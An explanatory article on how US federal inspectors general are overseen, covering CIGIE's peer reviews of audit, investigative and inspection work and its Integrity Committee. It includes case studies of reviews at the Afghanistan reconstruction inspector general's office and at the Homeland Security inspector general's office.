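# Who oversees the inspectors general: CIGIE peer review and the Integrity Committee

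## Inspectors general and the council that oversees them

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent office inside a US federal agency, called the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The office audits the agency's programmes, investigates fraud and misconduct by its employees, contractors and grantees, and recommends corrections. The present system is based on the Inspector General Act of 1978. As of July 2026, there were 70 IGs whose posts were created by statute, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. All of them belong to the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), through which they write professional standards, review one another's work and handle accusations against fellow IGs.

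### What an inspector general does

The modern inspector general dates from the 1970s, when congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. They also found that the department's own audit and investigative units were too weak to deal with it. A House committee recommended putting those units under a single official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that post in 1976, added one at the new Department of Energy in 1977, and extended the model to 12 more departments and agencies in 1978.

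IGs carry out audits, which usually cover a whole programme; inspections (or evaluations), which cover one facility or one aspect of a programme; and investigations, which concern what particular people did. When veterans were waiting too long for medical appointments, the Department of Veterans Affairs' IG audited waiting times at several medical centres across one regional network, inspected access to care at a single centre, and investigated employees at another who had allegedly manipulated waiting times to meet scheduling targets.

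Audits must follow the Government Auditing Standards, known as the Yellow Book, which the Comptroller General issues as head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. CIGIE writes the standards for inspections and investigations. The rules for inspections are somewhat lighter than those for audits. Inspection units, for instance, do not have to monitor their own quality and summarise the results every year, as audit organisations must.

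Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, now chapter 4 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, an IG works under the "general supervision" of the agency head. But the agency head may not stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, except in some national security cases. The IG also reports to Congress through semiannual reports, which the agency head must pass on unaltered. For flagrant problems, the IG writes a letter that the agency head must forward to Congress within seven days.

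An IG cannot order its agency to change anything, and relies instead on publicity, congressional attention, and evidence that prosecutors and managers can use. According to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*, in fiscal year 2024 more than 14,000 employees in 73 OIGs issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports and closed 20,968 investigations, on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion (excluding the intelligence agencies, whose budgets are secret). CIGIE puts the financial yield at $71.1 billion, or about $18 for every dollar spent. Of this, $52.7 billion is the value of audit recommendations, meaning costs that auditors questioned and money that managers could put to better use if they acted, so the Treasury will have got back less than $71.1 billion.

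Most IGs fall into one of two classes, which differ in how much power the people they audit have over them. The 33 establishment IGs serve the cabinet departments and larger agencies. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent and can remove them. The 30 designated federal entity IGs serve the Federal Reserve Board and smaller bodies, many of them boards and commissions. The head of the entity appoints the IG and can remove them, but if a board or commission is in charge, two-thirds of its members must agree to the removal in writing. In both classes, whoever removes an IG must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. Establishment IGs have their own appropriations accounts, while a designated federal entity IG's funds are part of the agency's account, which the Congressional Research Service notes may make them easier to reallocate. The other seven IGs have separate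 statutes. Five serve legislative bodies, including GAO, one serves the CIA, and one serves the intelligence community as a whole.

### Why an overseer needs overseeing

IGs are hard to supervise for the same reason they were made independent. In 1978 the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs argued that the new offices would remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit. If an agency head could grade the IG's audits or open an inquiry into the IG at will, the same conflict would return, because an agency head embarrassed by an audit could respond by investigating the auditor.

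Leaving IGs without oversight also has risks. They can subpoena documents, put witnesses under oath and go directly to almost any agency record, and they often know which employees have complained in confidence. According to CIGIE's *IG Act History*, special agents in many of the offices have also had the power to carry firearms and make arrests since 2002. In fiscal 2024 the offices' work led to 3,675 successful prosecutions and 3,037 personnel actions. An IG who slants a finding or reveals a whistleblower's name can seriously harm people who have few ways to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* (2023) adds that misconduct by an IG may damage trust more than the same misconduct by another official, because an IG's job includes reporting on employees' misconduct.

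Other possible overseers each have a drawback. The Justice Department prosecutes crimes, but much of what an IG might do wrong, such as bullying staff or wasting money, is not necessarily criminal. Congress oversees IGs directly through hearings and requests for information, but its committees are poorly placed to sift every complaint or re-examine audit files. The President can dismiss an establishment IG, but Congress has worried most about independence when a President or agency head dismisses an IG.

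The remaining option is oversight by other IGs. *Executive Order 12993*, which President Clinton signed in 1996, called for an "independent investigative mechanism" for administrative allegations against IGs and some of their staff, and gave that role to a committee the IGs' own councils had already set up. Peers know the work, and an IG at one department has no stake in the programmes that a colleague audits at another. But IGs share an interest in their collective reputation, and any of them may later be reviewed by the office they are now judging. Whether peer oversight works depends largely on how well the rules limit the influence of those interests.

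### From presidential councils to CIGIE

The councils of inspectors general (IGs) began under White House control. President Reagan created the first, the President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, through *Executive Order 12301* (1981). Its chair was the Deputy Director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that prepares the federal budget and oversees agency management. In 1988 Congress provided for 30 more offices of inspector general, whose heads the agencies themselves would appoint. *Executive Order 12805* (1992) gave these agency-appointed IGs their own council, the Executive Council on Integrity and Efficiency, alongside the one for presidential appointees. OMB's Deputy Director for Management chaired both.

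A President can abolish a council created by executive order. The 1992 order revoked an earlier one from January 1988. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 merged the two councils into CIGIE and established it in statute as an independent entity within the executive branch. Only Congress can now abolish CIGIE, and a bill introduced in 2026 would do so. The statute did not prevent a dispute over CIGIE's funding in 2025.

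The Act also changed the council's leadership. Under section 424 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the members elect one of the IGs as chair for a two-year term. The chair runs the council day to day, calls meetings at least six times a year, hires staff, sets up committees and appoints a vice chair, who must come from a different class of IG. The Deputy Director for Management at OMB, the President's budget office, remains on the council as executive chair. The executive chair presides at meetings, may authorise agencies to pool money for the council's work, and receives the reports of misconduct investigations.

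Six of the seats belong to people who are not IGs. Besides the OMB deputy they are the Controller of the Office of Federal Financial Management, a senior FBI official, the Director of the Office of Government Ethics, the Deputy Director of the Office of Personnel Management, and the Special Counsel. The last of these heads the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates prohibited personnel practices in the federal workforce, such as retaliation against whistleblowers. (It has nothing to do with the special counsels whom attorneys general appoint for sensitive criminal cases.)

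Counts of the council's size vary. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), an audit covering fiscal 2021 to early 2025, reports 74 members paying contributions. CIGIE's report for fiscal 2024 gives 73 OIGs, and the Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory IGs as of July 2026. Much of the gap is probably due to timing, since Congress has sometimes created temporary special IGs, such as the one for reconstruction in Afghanistan, and none was still operating by July 2026.

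In fiscal 2024 the council worked through nine standing committees. Three cover professional matters in audit, inspection and evaluation, and investigations. Others deal with the budget, legislation, technology and professional development, and one, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, has a large data operation for tracing fraud in Covid relief programmes. The ninth is the Integrity Committee. CIGIE also runs a training institute, which enrolled 6,113 students that year, and a public website with more than 30,000 OIG reports. When an IG post falls vacant, the council recommends candidates to whoever makes the appointment.

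The council has limited authority over its members. They must follow its professional standards and take part in its projects, but only as far as other law permits. By statute, the council's existence does not alter any individual member's authority or responsibilities. The statute does not let the chair tell an IG what to audit, and the council cannot dismiss an IG.

### Two questions about an inspector general

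CIGIE oversees its members through peer reviews of their offices' work and through the Integrity Committee, which examines the conduct of individuals.

In a peer review, one OIG examines another against written standards. Congress made these reviews mandatory for audit work in 1988. The law requires reviewers to determine whether the office has internal quality controls "in place and operating" and whether its auditors follow established standards, policies and procedures. Only federal audit bodies, including GAO, may carry out the review, so private accounting firms are excluded. CIGIE manages the process and runs similar reviews of inspections and investigations. Reviews follow a regular schedule and do not depend on suspected wrongdoing. Each IG must publish the result in a semiannual report, together with any recommendations from earlier reviews that the office has not yet carried out.

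The Integrity Committee acts in response to complaints. It takes noncriminal allegations against what GAO calls covered persons: the IGs, senior staff who report directly to an IG or hold posts an IG has designated, and the Special Counsel and Deputy Special Counsel. To qualify, an allegation must involve abuse of authority, substantial misconduct (gross mismanagement or gross waste of funds, for example), a substantial breach of a law or regulation, or behaviour that falls short of the independence and integrity that the post demands. Complaints that point to a crime go to the Justice Department, and those about prohibited personnel practices go to the Office of Special Counsel.

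The distinction matters because an IG's conduct may not reflect the quality of the office's work. An IG who mistreats staff may still run an office whose audits are well documented, and a peer reviewer sampling audit files would probably not notice the mistreatment. An honest, well-liked IG may run an office whose auditors skip supervisory checks and draw conclusions that their evidence does not support, even though there may be no misconduct for anyone to report.

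Neither peer reviewers nor the Integrity Committee can punish anyone. Peer reviewers issue an opinion and recommendations to the office they reviewed. The Integrity Committee sends its findings, with any recommendation for discipline, to the President or the head of the designated federal entity, and to committees of Congress. The appointing authority then decides whether to act. At a designated federal entity, that authority is also the person the IG was auditing.

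Peer review and the Integrity Committee would probably both miss an IG who avoids awkward subjects, for example by auditing travel expenses while a major programme goes wrong. The office's work can meet every standard, and the IG commits no definable wrong unless the avoidance is so plain that it amounts to conduct undermining independence. Peer reviewers look at how an office did the audits it chose to do. The members of Congress who read its semiannual reports are best placed to notice what it left out.

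## How one inspector general's office reviews another

An inspector general's office that works under the Yellow Book must have independent reviewers examine its audit work at least once every three years, as GAO's *Peer Review Reports* explains. The reviewers focus on the office's system of quality control, the policies and procedures that keep its audits up to standard, such as a rule that a supervisor must check the evidence before a report goes out.

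The reviewers open individual audit files to check whether this system works in practice. They do not repeat the audits or tell the audited agency whether a particular conclusion was right.

### Who reviews whom

CIGIE's Audit Committee administers the audit reviews (CIGIE 2026). CIGIE publishes the schedule three years at a time, and its *IG Peer Reviews* web page lists one for 2026 to 2028, issued in March 2026. Some offices have been reviewed on a regular cycle. For example, AmeriCorps OIG's *Peer Reviews* lists audit reviews from 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2024.

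An office knows well in advance roughly when reviewers will come, so it can update its manuals and brief its staff. It has less room to improve its audit files, because reviewers look at finished work. CIGIE's *Checklist for Review Engagements Performed by the Office of Inspector General*, issued in March 2026, includes a question on whether auditors who added documents to a completed file recorded why and when they did so, and who made and reviewed the change.

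CIGIE bans two offices from reviewing each other in direct exchange, the arrangement in which the temptation to go easy on a future reviewer is strongest. Under its *Quality Assurance Review Guidelines for Offices of Investigations* (2025), a reviewing office "cannot review an OIG that conducted its last Investigations or Audit QAR" (quality assurance review, the guidelines' term for a peer review). Because audit reviews count too, the Agriculture Department's office may not review the Labor Department's investigations if Labor's office conducted Agriculture's last audit review. The only exception is for unusual circumstances, and a committee of the offices' heads of investigations must approve it.

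CIGIE's *2022-2025 Final Peer Review Schedule* (2022) lists each office's last reviewer beside its next one, so it is easy to see when two offices swap reviews. Labor's office had last reviewed Agriculture's and was due to review Homeland Security's, while the Postal Service's office was due to review Agriculture's. In this chain, an office does not review its own reviewer. But the ban on swaps covers only the most recent review, so two offices could still review each other if another reviewer came in between, and three could review one another in a circle.

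The investigative guidelines add rules about who may take part:

- A team member should not have worked for the reviewed office in the previous three years, or the previous five if he or she held a senior post there.
- An office with a failing rating may not review anyone until it has earned a passing one.
- Where feasible, CIGIE pairs offices of similar size and with similar law enforcement powers. This gives the reviewed office judges who understand its circumstances, but it also shrinks the pool, and in a small pool the same offices will meet more often.

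### The agreement and the system on paper

Before work starts, the two offices sign a memorandum of understanding. Memoranda were already part of audit reviews under CIGIE's *Guide for Conducting External Peer Reviews of the Audit Organizations* (2009), and in 2025 CIGIE made them mandatory for investigative reviews. The memorandum for an investigative review must specify the units and period under review, who will staff the review and when, how the reviewers will raise preliminary findings, who signs and receives the report, and how the offices will answer later requests for the review's records, such as those under the Freedom of Information Act.

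The memorandum between the two offices gives the office under review a say in the terms of the review, within limits set by the CIGIE guidelines. The offices may adapt it for matters such as national security, but they may not use it to change the ratings or definitions or to dispense with a final report. They should also take care not to restrict the reviewers' access unreasonably. If restrictions remain, the offices may have to treat them as a limit on the scope of the review, which the reviewers must then disclose in their opinion letter.

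The reviewed office also has to document its system. Under CIGIE's 2020 audit guide, it did this in an appendix called "Policies and Procedures". CIGIE's training slides, *Implementing a Yellow Book System of Quality Management, Part 1* (2025), describe how the office used the first column to match its own guidance to each Yellow Book requirement. A reviewer could see from that column where the office had no policy. The March 2026 guide replaces the appendix with a "System Design Summary" because of the 2024 edition of the Yellow Book.

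### Which audits the reviewers open

Reviewers test a selection of audits, choosing files where the office is most likely to have fallen short. When the Tennessee Valley Authority's OIG reviewed the Interior Department's, its team interviewed Interior's staff and studied how the audit organisation worked and how its quality control was designed. The team used this to assess the risks in the audit work, then selected audits and administrative files, according to TVA OIG's *System Review Report* (2026). GAO suggested in *External Peer Review*, a section of an earlier Yellow Book, that a team might also take a sample from each major kind of work, such as financial audits and performance audits (which examine how well a programme runs).

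Because the sample is not random, reviewers cannot use the number of bad files in it to estimate how common bad audits are in the office. If two of six files are bad, the reviewers may simply have guessed well about where to look.

When an office hires a private accounting firm to do an audit, reviewers check whether the office had controls to ensure that the firm followed professional standards, but they express no opinion on the office's monitoring. NARA OIG's *Peer Review Report* (2026), which covers the office at the National Archives, explains that monitoring a contractor is not an audit, so the Yellow Book's requirements do not apply to it. The reviewers of Peace Corps OIG (2026) also applied these limited procedures and gave the office a rating of pass. If an office contracts out its agency's largest financial audit, its rating will be based on its other work.

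CIGIE (2014) introduced a "modified" peer review for offices that have done no Yellow Book audits or attestation work in three years and so have no recent audits to test.

The reviewers then fill in a checklist for each audit. The 2026 guide has separate checklists for financial audits, performance audits and several kinds of attestation work, in which auditors report on someone else's claim. Another checklist covers the office's compliance with general standards, such as those on training and independence. The guide also includes an optional staff survey.

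Peer reviewers use checklists to examine an office's work. For example, one covers "review engagements", in which auditors consider whether an agency's claim needs any material change to be fairly stated. The peer reviewers answer 30 questions about the file with yes, no or not applicable, and nearly every question cites the relevant paragraph of the standards. They record whether the auditors documented threats to their independence, whether the staff were properly supervised, whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether the auditors assembled the final file within 60 days of releasing the report. They ask the audit team to explain any exceptions, then conclude whether the office complied with the Yellow Book and its own policies.

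Reviewers can answer many of the checklist's questions by looking for a document. Others, such as whether the evidence was sufficient, require them to think through the audit. Reviewers may modify the checklist, which CIGIE tells them is no substitute for an auditor's judgment.

### From a failed check to a rating

An audit review ends in a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. GAO's *Developing Peer Review Communications for Observed Matters*, a flow chart for the 2024 Yellow Book, shows how reviewers reach that rating. They start with "matters", which are circumstances that deserve a closer look and often include "no" answers on a checklist. They then group the matters, evaluate them together, and consider whether any amount to a more serious problem.

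| Level | Test | Rating if nothing is more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | A circumstance that warrants further consideration | Pass |
| Finding | There is more than a remote possibility that the office would not perform or report its audits to professional standards | Pass |
| Deficiency | One or more findings that, because of their nature, causes, pattern or pervasiveness, could leave the office without reasonable assurance of meeting the standards in one or more important respects | Pass with deficiencies |
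| Significant deficiency | The office's system does not provide reasonable assurance of meeting the standards | Fail |

In the last two rows, a deficiency means the office could lose its reasonable assurance in some important respect, while a significant deficiency means it does not have that assurance. None of the definitions sets a number of failed checks for a given rating.

An office can also pass despite some criticism, because findings that fall short of a deficiency do not lower the rating. Reviewers may put these findings in a separate letter of comment. TVA OIG sent Interior's office such a letter in March 2026 about a finding it did not consider significant enough to affect its opinion.

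In an invented example, the OIG of a Federal Canal Authority carries out review engagements on the Authority's claims about its toll income and repair spending. A peer review team opens four files and goes through the checklist for each.

- In the first file, the auditors assembled their documents 75 days after releasing the report, when the limit is 60. The reviewers answer "no".
- In the second, there is no record that the auditors considered their independence. The checklist warns that some offices keep such records centrally, so the reviewers ask, and the office produces them. The answer is "yes".
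- In the third, nothing shows that a supervisor looked at the work before the report went out. That is a "no" on supervision.
- The fourth has the same gap. The auditors also knew that the Authority's list of toll receipts contained errors, did not raise this with the Authority, and relied on the list anyway. The reviewers answer "no" on supervision, on the handling of unreliable information, and on the sufficiency of the evidence.

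The team now has five "no" answers. It decides that the late file was a one-off and drops it, since the auditor was on sick leave and the other three files were on time. Both gaps in supervision arose because the supervisor's post was vacant and the office had no rule about who should step in. That is a finding, because the same thing could easily happen again. The team also calls it a deficiency, because the problem is in the office's system, would recur with every vacancy, and allowed a conclusion in the fourth file that the evidence did not support.

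The team decides that the deficiency is not significant, because the first two audits were sound and the office had found the vacancy problem through its own monitoring and begun to fix it. The team concludes that the system still provides reasonable assurance overall and gives a rating of pass with deficiencies.

Slightly different facts would change the rating. If a supervisor had reviewed both audits but forgotten to sign, the team would probably classify the problem as a finding, and the office would pass with a letter of comment. If all four audits had gone unsupervised and the office's monitoring had missed it, the team could reasonably have failed the office. The cause and extent of the failures matter more than their number, and another team might defend a different rating on the same five answers. Reviewers have real discretion here, and a wish to go easy on a peer could do the most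 harm at this stage without leaving evidence.

Because the checklists are standard, results can be compared across many offices. DoD OIG's *Summary Evaluation on External Peer Reviews at the Department of Defense* (2020) did this for the Defense Department's audit organisations, using the CIGIE checklists to categorise the deficiencies that reviewers had reported.

### The report, the reply and the follow-up

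If the rating is pass with deficiencies, the report must describe the deficiencies, and if it is fail, the report must also describe the significant deficiencies. The reviewed office can reply before the report is final. CIGIE's guidelines for investigative reviews give the steps and recommended times. Within 30 days of the visit, the reviewers hand over a discussion draft and hold an exit meeting with the IG or senior managers. They then have 15 days to prepare a formal draft, the office has 15 days to comment, and the reviewers have 15 more days to issue the final report. The report must include the office's written response in full, with the reviewers' rebuttal if they need one. These steps take about 75 days in total, slightly longer than the guidelines' target of one to two months.

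If an audit review is running late, CIGIE has a template for requesting an extension.

Section 989C of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires IGs to publish their peer review results and open recommendations in their semiannual reports. According to CIGIE's guidance on the section, an IG must also list any recommendations from its reviews of other offices that those offices have not fully implemented. An unimplemented or partly implemented recommendation should therefore appear in both offices' reports, which a congressional aide could compare.

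When CIGIE's Audit Committee asked offices what needed revising in the 2009 audit guide, one replied that the guide did not require the review team to follow up on its recommendations. The investigative rules now call for more follow-up. The reviewed office should send a memorandum on its corrective actions 45 days after the final report. After a failing rating, the reviewers and CIGIE's Investigations Committee decide whether the office must also send regular updates. The committee and the office then agree when to close each recommendation.

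In the audit programme, the natural time to check whether the office has fixed a problem is the next review, which may be three years away.

### From quality control to quality management

The 2024 Yellow Book changed what an audit office must have in place, and CIGIE rewrote its peer review guide to match. The change started in the private accounting profession, where the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants released new standards in 2022 on how audit organisations manage quality. GAO built them into the 2024 edition. CIGIE's *Update of the Guide for Conducting Peer Reviews of Audit Organizations* (2026) describes the old approach, quality control, as traditional and based on checklists, and the new one, quality management, as a system in which an office identifies risks to audit quality and acts before problems occur.

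In practice, an office works through a cycle. It starts from quality objectives that the Yellow Book sets under six headings:

- governance and leadership
- independence, legal and ethical requirements
- the decision to take on or continue an audit
- the performance of audits
- resources
- information and communication

For each objective, the office identifies what could go wrong. A risk is a quality risk if there is a reasonable possibility that it will occur and it would harm one or more objectives. The office must design policies or procedures to respond to every quality risk. It then monitors whether these responses work and fixes those that do not. At least once a year, a senior official concludes whether the whole system provides reasonable assurance.

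CIGIE's training slides suggest finding risks by stating the opposite of an objective. For example, the objective that audit teams understand and fulfil their responsibilities becomes the risk that they do not. An office could respond to that risk with an engagement quality review, in which someone evaluates the team's main judgments before the report goes out. The Yellow Book does not require these reviews, but an office must decide whether it needs them. An accompanying toolkit gives more than 70 examples of quality risks to start from.

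Much of the 2026 guide looks like the 2020 one. The appendices keep their letters, and financial audits, performance audits, attestation work and the monitoring of private accountants still have separate checklists. CIGIE says its update dealt mainly with the Yellow Book's fifth chapter, on quality management and peer review. The clearest difference is in the first appendix, where the System Design Summary replaces Policies and Procedures.

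Under the 2020 guide, reviewers could compare an office's manual with the standards line by line. Now they must also assess whether the office has designed its risk system well and runs it effectively, and no standard can list every risk that a particular office should have foreseen. An office with a detailed manual might do badly if it has never considered what could go wrong. An office could also simply copy the toolkit's examples, and a reviewer whose own office had done the same might not notice the problem.

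The change may be modest for many offices. In a Q&A published in December 2025, GAO wrote that an office was unlikely to need an entirely new set of policies if its existing ones met the 2018 Yellow Book standards and its peer reviews were clean.

Both guides will remain in use for some time. Reviewers use the 2020 guide for work under the 2018 Yellow Book and the 2026 guide for work under the 2024 edition, and a single review may need both. According to CIGIE's *QMC Toolkit for Implementing Quality Risk Assessments* (2025), the 2024 edition applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025, and to financial audits of periods that begin on or after that date. Offices had to have their new systems in place by the same day, though the vendor AssurX (2026) reports that federal audit offices could wait until March 16, 2026, because of the lapse in government funding in late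 2025. The National Archives review of February 2026 followed the 2020 guide throughout.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) gives offices until December 15, 2026, to complete the first evaluation of their new systems, so it will be some time before anyone knows how strictly peer reviewers judge an office that overlooked an important risk.

### Reviews of investigations

Investigative peer reviews exist largely because many OIG investigators have law enforcement powers. Reviewers judge whether an office follows CIGIE's Quality Standards for Investigations and whether its internal safeguards ensure that its agents use those powers properly. They assess the safeguards using guidelines from the Attorney General, which call for a review at least once every three years. Reviews are compulsory for any CIGIE member that has statutory law enforcement powers or whose investigators the US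 Marshals Service has deputised. CIGIE strongly encourages other offices to take part. The Integrity Committee also relies on these reviews.

Reviewers can give only two ratings, compliant and non-compliant. They move from observations to findings to deficiencies much as audit reviewers do, but one deficiency is generally enough for a non-compliant rating. CIGIE softens this by requiring "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, for a deficiency. Problems in a few files, or in an area outside the office's control, generally do not count against it, and neither does breaking an internal rule that is stricter than the standards. Reviewers also look favourably on problems that the office corrects on the spot before the final report. A team that finds a real but contained failure has to choose between a harsh rating and a mild one, and the guidelines lean towards the mild one. They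 describe the programme as "positive and constructive rather than negative or punitive".

The reviewers visit for five to ten days and read closed case files. The minimum sample depends on how many cases the office closed in the previous 12 months:

| Cases closed | Minimum sample |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | All |
| 21–100 | 20 |
| 101–500 | 30 |
| 501 or more | 50 |

Reviewers will examine at least a fifth of the cases at an office that closed 100, but may examine only a twentieth at one that closed 1,000. They may add older cases if the sample is too small or suggests a problem, but should generally not go back more than 24 months. Because reviews are about three years apart, most cases that an office closes in the first year after a review will never be sampled. Offices normally get at least a year's notice of a review, so an office that wanted to could take particular care in the months that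 reviewers will sample.

Reviewers may also interview staff, typically a quarter to half of those at a location, to find out whether they know and follow the rules. They can ask "Are firearms and other sensitive items safeguarded in your OIG?" but should not ask "Do you like your management?", because the interviews are not meant to measure morale or office atmosphere.

If the two offices disagree about a draft, their heads of investigations try to settle it first, and then the two IGs try. If they fail, the reviewed IG can take the dispute to CIGIE's Investigations Committee, which may side with either office, ask for more work, or appoint a new team.

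The final report consists of an opinion letter with the rating and a separate observations letter, in which the reviewers praise good practice and suggest improvements. No one tracks whether the office adopts the suggestions. The reviewers send both letters to the reviewed office and to CIGIE, and they send the opinion letter to the Attorney General if the office gets its law enforcement powers through the Inspector General Act. Under the CIGIE guidelines, the reviewed office can choose whether to give the letters to the head of its agency or publish them.

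### Reviews of inspections and evaluations

Reviewers of inspections and evaluations measure an office's work against the Blue Book, CIGIE's standards for them, and use the same ratings as for audits. *External Peer Review Final Report* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management OIG's review of the Peace Corps OIG, shows the usual form. The two offices worked under a memorandum of understanding, and the reviewers followed CIGIE's July 2023 guide. They gave a rating of pass in their opinion on the system of quality control in effect for the year ended March 31, 2026. An office gets a full review if it has issued at least one Blue Book report in the three years before the cycle starts. Otherwise it gets a modified review, which covers only its policies and procedures.

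CIGIE groups the offices by size for these reviews. Its *FY2027-2029 IE Peer Review Schedule* (2026) defines a small office as having up to ten full-time staff and up to four reports, names each office's reviewer, and allows six months from the start of the review to the report. The reviewers change from those in CIGIE's *FY24-26 IE Peer Review Schedule* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's office had AmeriCorps as its reviewer in 2024 and will have the Peace Corps in 2027. The Library of Congress's reviewer changes from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to the US Agency for International Development, and the Architect of the Capitol's changes from the US Agency for International Development to the General Services Administration.

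The new schedule also has some offices reviewing others soon after being reviewed themselves. The report on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's office is due on September 30, 2027. The next day, that office starts its review of the Denali Commission's office, which is due at the end of March 2028. The day after that report is due, the Denali Commission's office begins reviewing the Election Assistance Commission's. The Denali Commission's and Election Assistance Commission's offices each have ten or fewer staff, so a handful of people will have to undergo a review and conduct one within a year, alongside their ordinary work.

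## What peer reviews have caught and missed

Nearly every office passes its peer review. In November 2010 Jon Rymer, the IG of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and chair of CIGIE's Audit Committee, told a Senate subcommittee that 55 of the 58 audit reviews between 2006 and 2010 had ended in a pass and three in a pass with deficiencies, and that he knew of no failures. Richard Moore, the Tennessee Valley Authority's IG and chair of the Investigations Committee, said there had been about 50 investigative reviews since 2003, two of which had found an office out of compliance. Both counts come from the hearing record, *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan* (U.S. Senate, 2011).

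These counts are more than 15 years old. CIGIE's peer review page gives the schedule for the 2023 to 2025 audit cycle but no ratings, which each office publishes itself. A few results are not enough to show whether the proportion of passes has changed. If about one review in 20 still ended in something worse than a pass, a reader who picked ten reports at random would probably find only passes.

A high pass rate could mean that the offices do careful work, that they prepare well for reviews they know are coming, or that reviewers are lenient. Some individual cases give a better idea of what reviewers notice than the rate does.

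### The Afghanistan reconstruction office

Congress created the office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in January 2008 to oversee spending that had passed $51 billion by 2010. Its first head was Arnold Fields, a retired Marine Corps major general. By March 2009, more than seven months after he took the post, his office had not completed any original audit or investigation. That December three senators asked the President to have the office reviewed. In February 2010 Fields himself asked CIGIE for a review at least 18 months before one was due, which no IG had done before.

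CIGIE assembled three teams totaling 26 people from seven OIGs. One team reviewed SIGAR's audits and another its investigations, as in ordinary peer reviews. The third assessed the rest of the office's management against the Silver Book, CIGIE's general standards for running an OIG.

Rymer's audit team examined all 12 audits that SIGAR had issued, partly to give a young office the chance to show that it was improving. Rymer's written statement, *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan* (2010), describes five deficiencies:

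| Area | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | SIGAR had no programme for checking its finished audits |
| Planning | Managers never approved 8 of 10 audit plans, and approved the other two 4 and 31 days before the final report |
| Documentation and supervision | The files for a third of the audits did not follow SIGAR's own manual |
| Reporting | Seven of 12 reports did not clearly present the basic elements of a finding, and in six of those the recommendations did not follow logically from the findings |
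| Independent referencing | For five audits, staff did not complete the check of the report against its evidence |

SIGAR's audit managers told the team that they had put productivity ahead of quality control. Even so, on July 14, 2010, the team gave SIGAR a rating of pass with deficiencies. It considered SIGAR's written policies sound, since the office had taken most of them from its counterpart for Iraq, but the auditors often did not follow them. Rymer told the subcommittee that about two-thirds of the audits complied on most points. But the team had also found that eight out of ten plans were unapproved, and it could have defended a fail.

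The investigative reviewers found SIGAR not in compliance, based on ten findings. Agents did not know the Attorney General's guidelines, which cover the use of deadly force, confidential informants and surveillance, and the office had no investigative policies before April 2010. According to Moore's written statement for the same hearing, *Oversight of Reconstruction Contracts in Afghanistan* (2010), SIGAR had put off hiring investigators while it waited for one candidate to agree to lead them. The candidate turned the job down, and the office lost almost a year. Moore referred the finding of noncompliance to the Attorney General, who could have suspended the office's law enforcement powers.

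Senators were most concerned about which audits SIGAR had chosen to do. Rymer could not recall a single contract audit in Fields's first 16 months. Of the 12 audits his team examined, three dealt with internal controls and nine with compliance with US or international policy. SIGAR had also studied women's participation in the Afghan election. Both Rymer's team and the management team had concerns about how the office chose its subjects, but none of the five audit deficiencies dealt with this. The management team raised it among its 22 suggestions, which did not affect any rating. That team found that SIGAR had made no formal risk assessment for its audit plan, and some of the officials and congressional staff it interviewed doubted that SIGAR was doing the "right audits", though others were satisfied. An ordinary peer review would probably have reported the unapproved plans and left out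 the missing contract audits, or mentioned them only briefly.

SIGAR accepted all 22 suggestions. Fields then gave a no-bid $96,000 contract to a former Defense Department IG to monitor SIGAR's corrections and report on them to the Justice Department. A bipartisan group of senators called for Fields's removal, and the watchdog group POGO thought the contract had prompted their call. Fields announced his resignation on January 10, 2011, less than a week after firing two of his top deputies, according to ENR's *Shake Up at SIGAR*.

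Two of the original reviewers returned to SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, in the first week of January 2011 to check on the ten findings. CIGIE's *Review of Remediation Relating to the Report on the Qualitative Assessment Review*, a letter dated February 25, 2011, reported that SIGAR's investigations now complied. The original rating stood because a peer review judges a past period. CIGIE scheduled the next full review of investigations for mid-2013.

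The reviews produced a detailed public record and led to a quick correction on the investigative side. But conditions were unusually favourable. Fields had asked for the reviews, senators were waiting for the results, and reviewers from several offices read every audit and every closed investigation.

### Homeland Security's withdrawn audits

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) OIG found problems with its own audit reports before its peers did. In 2017 and 2018 the office retracted 13 reports that its emergency management unit had issued between 2013 and 2017. According to GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021), an internal review had found that the reports might not meet the Yellow Book standards. The office acknowledged in its retraction letters that some "may have lacked sufficient and appropriate evidence to support conclusions". At a U.S. House hearing, a lawmaker said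 the reports had wrongly shown the Federal Emergency Management Agency's disaster response in a favourable light.

Peer reviews are due every three years, so at least one should have taken place while the unit was issuing these reports. The reviewers may not have opened any of the unit's files, because an audit peer review generally covers one year's work and the unit was only part of a large audit office. It is also possible that they opened one and missed the weakness.

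In 2018 peer reviewers rated the office pass with deficiency because of the same problem. They recommended that it find the root cause, update its policies, verify that the changes worked, and schedule an extra peer review ahead of the normal cycle. The office agreed and later closed all four recommendations, but GAO found that it had not fully carried out some of them. An office can therefore report to Congress that it has no open peer review recommendations even though some of the work remains undone.

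The next review, in March 2021, ended in a pass. Three months later GAO criticised the DHS OIG's management at length and made 21 recommendations, all of which the office accepted. The office had operated without a strategic plan for four of the previous six years and had no organisation-wide quality assurance programme. Its audits had also become much slower, with 35 of 67 projects taking more than 18 months in fiscal 2020, compared with 8 of 102 in fiscal 2017. DHS staff had raised concerns about the accuracy of about 23 percent of the OIG's fiscal 2020 reports, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers slam DHS watchdog following report calling for ‘multi-year transformation’*.

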